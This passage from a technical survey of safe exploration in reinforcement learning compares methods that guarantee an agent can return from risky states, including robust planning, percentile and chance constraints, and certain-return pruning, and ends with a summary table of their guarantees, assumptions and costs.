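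These errors are conservative, because the enlarged set still contains all the real models. Removing the extra models would require the adversary to be consistent across states. The minimum at one bridge would then depend on what happened at the others, and the equation above would no longer hold.

Worst-case planning is also hard to combine with exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel remark that it seems impossible to use Nilim and El Ghaoui's method to constrain safety while maximising a different exploration objective. One difficulty is that the worst-case model for return may differ from the model used to compute the exploration reward. The same outbound policy then has two occupancy measures, and the constraint that both come from one policy is not linear. This difficulty disappears if return must be certain, because the agent can first remove every action that might lead to a state without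 a guaranteed way back, and then explore freely with the rest.

### Percentile constraints

A percentile constraint allows failure in a small share of the belief. It requires models with a return probability of at least 1−ε to have a total weight of at least 1−η. Unlike the average, it distinguishes between the two plans for the valley with ten possible models. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, it accepts only the plan that is certain to succeed in nine of them. But it does not limit how low the return probability can be in the remaining tenth.

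The linear program enforces a percentile constraint if the safety level δ is at least 1−εη, which follows from the earlier limit on the total weight of bad models. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this threshold is 0.995, where the allowance for uncertain moves is a quarter of what it is at δ = 0.98.

Enforcing the constraint exactly can be much harder. If η is smaller than the weight of any single model, every model must meet the requirement, so the percentile problem includes the every-model problem as a special case. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a method by Delage and Mannor (2007) for Gaussian uncertainty, but note that its safety guarantees are accurate only if the uncertainty about transitions is small.

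Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, approximate a percentile for a different risk, the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. Their agent can see which nearby states are unsafe but does not know its transition probabilities. It holds a separate belief about each action's outcomes, a Dirichlet distribution, which it updates by counting how often each outcome occurs. From these beliefs it estimates the mean m and variance V of the risk, assuming that it will take the safest actions afterwards. By Cantelli's inequality, the true risk is then at most

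m + √(V·C/(1−C))

with confidence at least C.

Suppose the belief about an action is equivalent to having seen 1 unsafe outcome in 100. The mean risk for the next step is 0.01, but the agent can be 95% confident only that the risk is at most 0.053. If the belief is equivalent to 10 unsafe outcomes in 1,000, that limit falls to 0.024, but the mean is still 0.01, so the mean model treats the two cases alike.

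For a single step, the mean and variance are exact. Over several steps, Mitta and colleagues approximate the risk linearly, so the confidence level is also approximate. They prove that the approximation improves with experience if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, which no agent can do in an environment with traps. Because its beliefs are separate, the agent also cannot learn about one slope by looking at another. The method does not check whether the agent can return, so a harmless-looking valley with no exit would have to be on the list of unsafe states for the agent to avoid it.

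### One policy for every model

Requiring one policy to get home in every model of a finite set preserves dependencies that are lost when uncertainties are treated as independent. In the example with two ways home, the policy "try one, then the other" meets this requirement, although both the linear program and the worst case under independent uncertainty give it a return probability of 0.

This accuracy makes the problem computationally hard. Van der Vegt and colleagues' PSPACE-completeness result applies when return must have probability 1. When the required probabilities are below 1, the problem is NP-hard even with two models.

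To be certain of return, the agent has to remember only which models its observations have not yet ruled out. With k models, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible sets of remaining models, which is 1,023 for ten models and about a million for twenty. A planner can handle a short list of models, such as a few rival maps of a valley, but not the 10⁶³ models of a grid world with 90 unseen squares, unless the problem has further structure.

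The requirement is also as strict as any worst-case rule, because the agent cannot enter a valley if even one model contains no way back from it, however small that model's weight.

### Certain return while the agent is learning

A constraint that requires return with probability 1 may still not protect an agent while it is learning. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* notes that methods based on constrained MDPs and on robust planning generally guarantee safety only during deployment, after learning.

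Observation alone cannot provide certainty when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent has crossed a bridge 1,000 times without an accident. If each crossing carried a 0.003 risk of an accident, the probability of 1,000 safe crossings would still be 0.05, so the agent's record hardly rules out such a risk. To be certain of returning, the agent has to know beforehand which outcomes are impossible.

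The agent needs to know only which next states are possible for each action, not how probable they are. With that information, a simple procedure finds the states from which return can be made certain. It removes every state from which no sequence of possible moves leads home, then removes every action that might lead to a removed state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so the procedure finishes quickly. An agent that chooses at random among the remaining actions gets home with probability 1 from every remaining state, so it can learn by trial and error within this region without losing the ability to return.

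In the three-state example, the procedure removes the search because it might lead to the trap. Moldovan and Abbeel allow safety levels below 1 because of this strictness.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) combines a condition of this kind with SafeMDP's growing safe set. The agent knows its transition probabilities but not which states are safe. A state must pass three tests: its own safety value must be acceptable, the agent must have a guaranteed way back from it to the starting set through acceptable states, and the agent must be able to reach it without risking a state that fails either of the first two tests. If a rover might skid sideways, for example, every square it might skid into must also pass. This allows random movement but not even a small risk of getting stuck.

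### Limits on the probability of an unsafe run

An occupancy-measure program can also limit the probability that a run is ever unsafe if the state includes memory, as in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. If the agent knows its transition probabilities and explores for N steps, we first compute the best return probability v(s) for every state, as before. We then add a flag to the state that turns on when the agent first enters a state with v(s) below 0.9 and stays on.

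Let x_N(s,1,a) be the probability that at step N the agent is in state s with the flag on, about to take action a. The constraint

Σₛ Σₐ x_N(s,1,a) ≤ η

is linear. It ensures that, with probability at least 1−η, the agent could have returned with probability at least 0.9 from every state it visited up to step N. This is much closer to a return "at any time" than the discounted average is.

As with a fixed recall time, the program needs separate variables for each step. On the Martian map, with 5,000 squares and four moves from each, a discounted program has 20,000 variables. A program for all 15,000 steps would have 600 million, counting both positions of the flag. The agent could plan over a shorter period, but it would have to count the part of η it had already used against its next plan, or the risks would add up again.

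If the agent has only a belief over models, it can use certified return probabilities to set the flag, and the penalty from Theorem 2 again gives a lower bound in the mean model. Both probabilities are then averages over models.

### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-safe linear program, Moldovan and Abbeel | Return probability of at least δ for each plan, averaged over runs, recall times and models | A correct belief | Two planning problems per step, both in the mean model |
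| SafeMDP | With probability 1−η, every state visited in the true environment is safe and has a way back | Known deterministic transitions; bounds on how fast and how roughly the safety value varies | Graph search, plus updates that grow with the cube of the number of measurements |
| Murali and colleagues | As for SafeMDP | Known deterministic transitions; a bound on how fast the safety value varies | Graph search, plus constant-time updates |
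| Bıyık and colleagues | A way back from every state visited in the true environment, without exception | Deterministic transitions, observed exactly; bounds on how fast outcomes vary | Polynomial in the number of states, which is exponential in the number of dimensions |
| Worst case with independent uncertainty | A minimum return probability in every model, averaged over runs | The true model is in the set | Dynamic programming, for one objective |
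| Approximate percentile, Mitta and colleagues | With confidence C under the belief, a low risk of entering an unsafe state in the next few steps | A correct belief, separate for each action; sight of nearby unsafe states | Repeated averaging over the next few steps |
| Certain return in every model | Return with probability 1 in every model | The true model is in a finite set | PSPACE-complete; polynomial for two models |
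| Certain return from a list of outcomes | Return with probability 1 in the true environment | A complete list of possible next states | Graph search |
| Limit on unsafe runs | With probability 1−η, no visit to a state with a return probability below 0.9 | Known transition probabilities; a fixed number of steps | Linear program with separate variables for every step |
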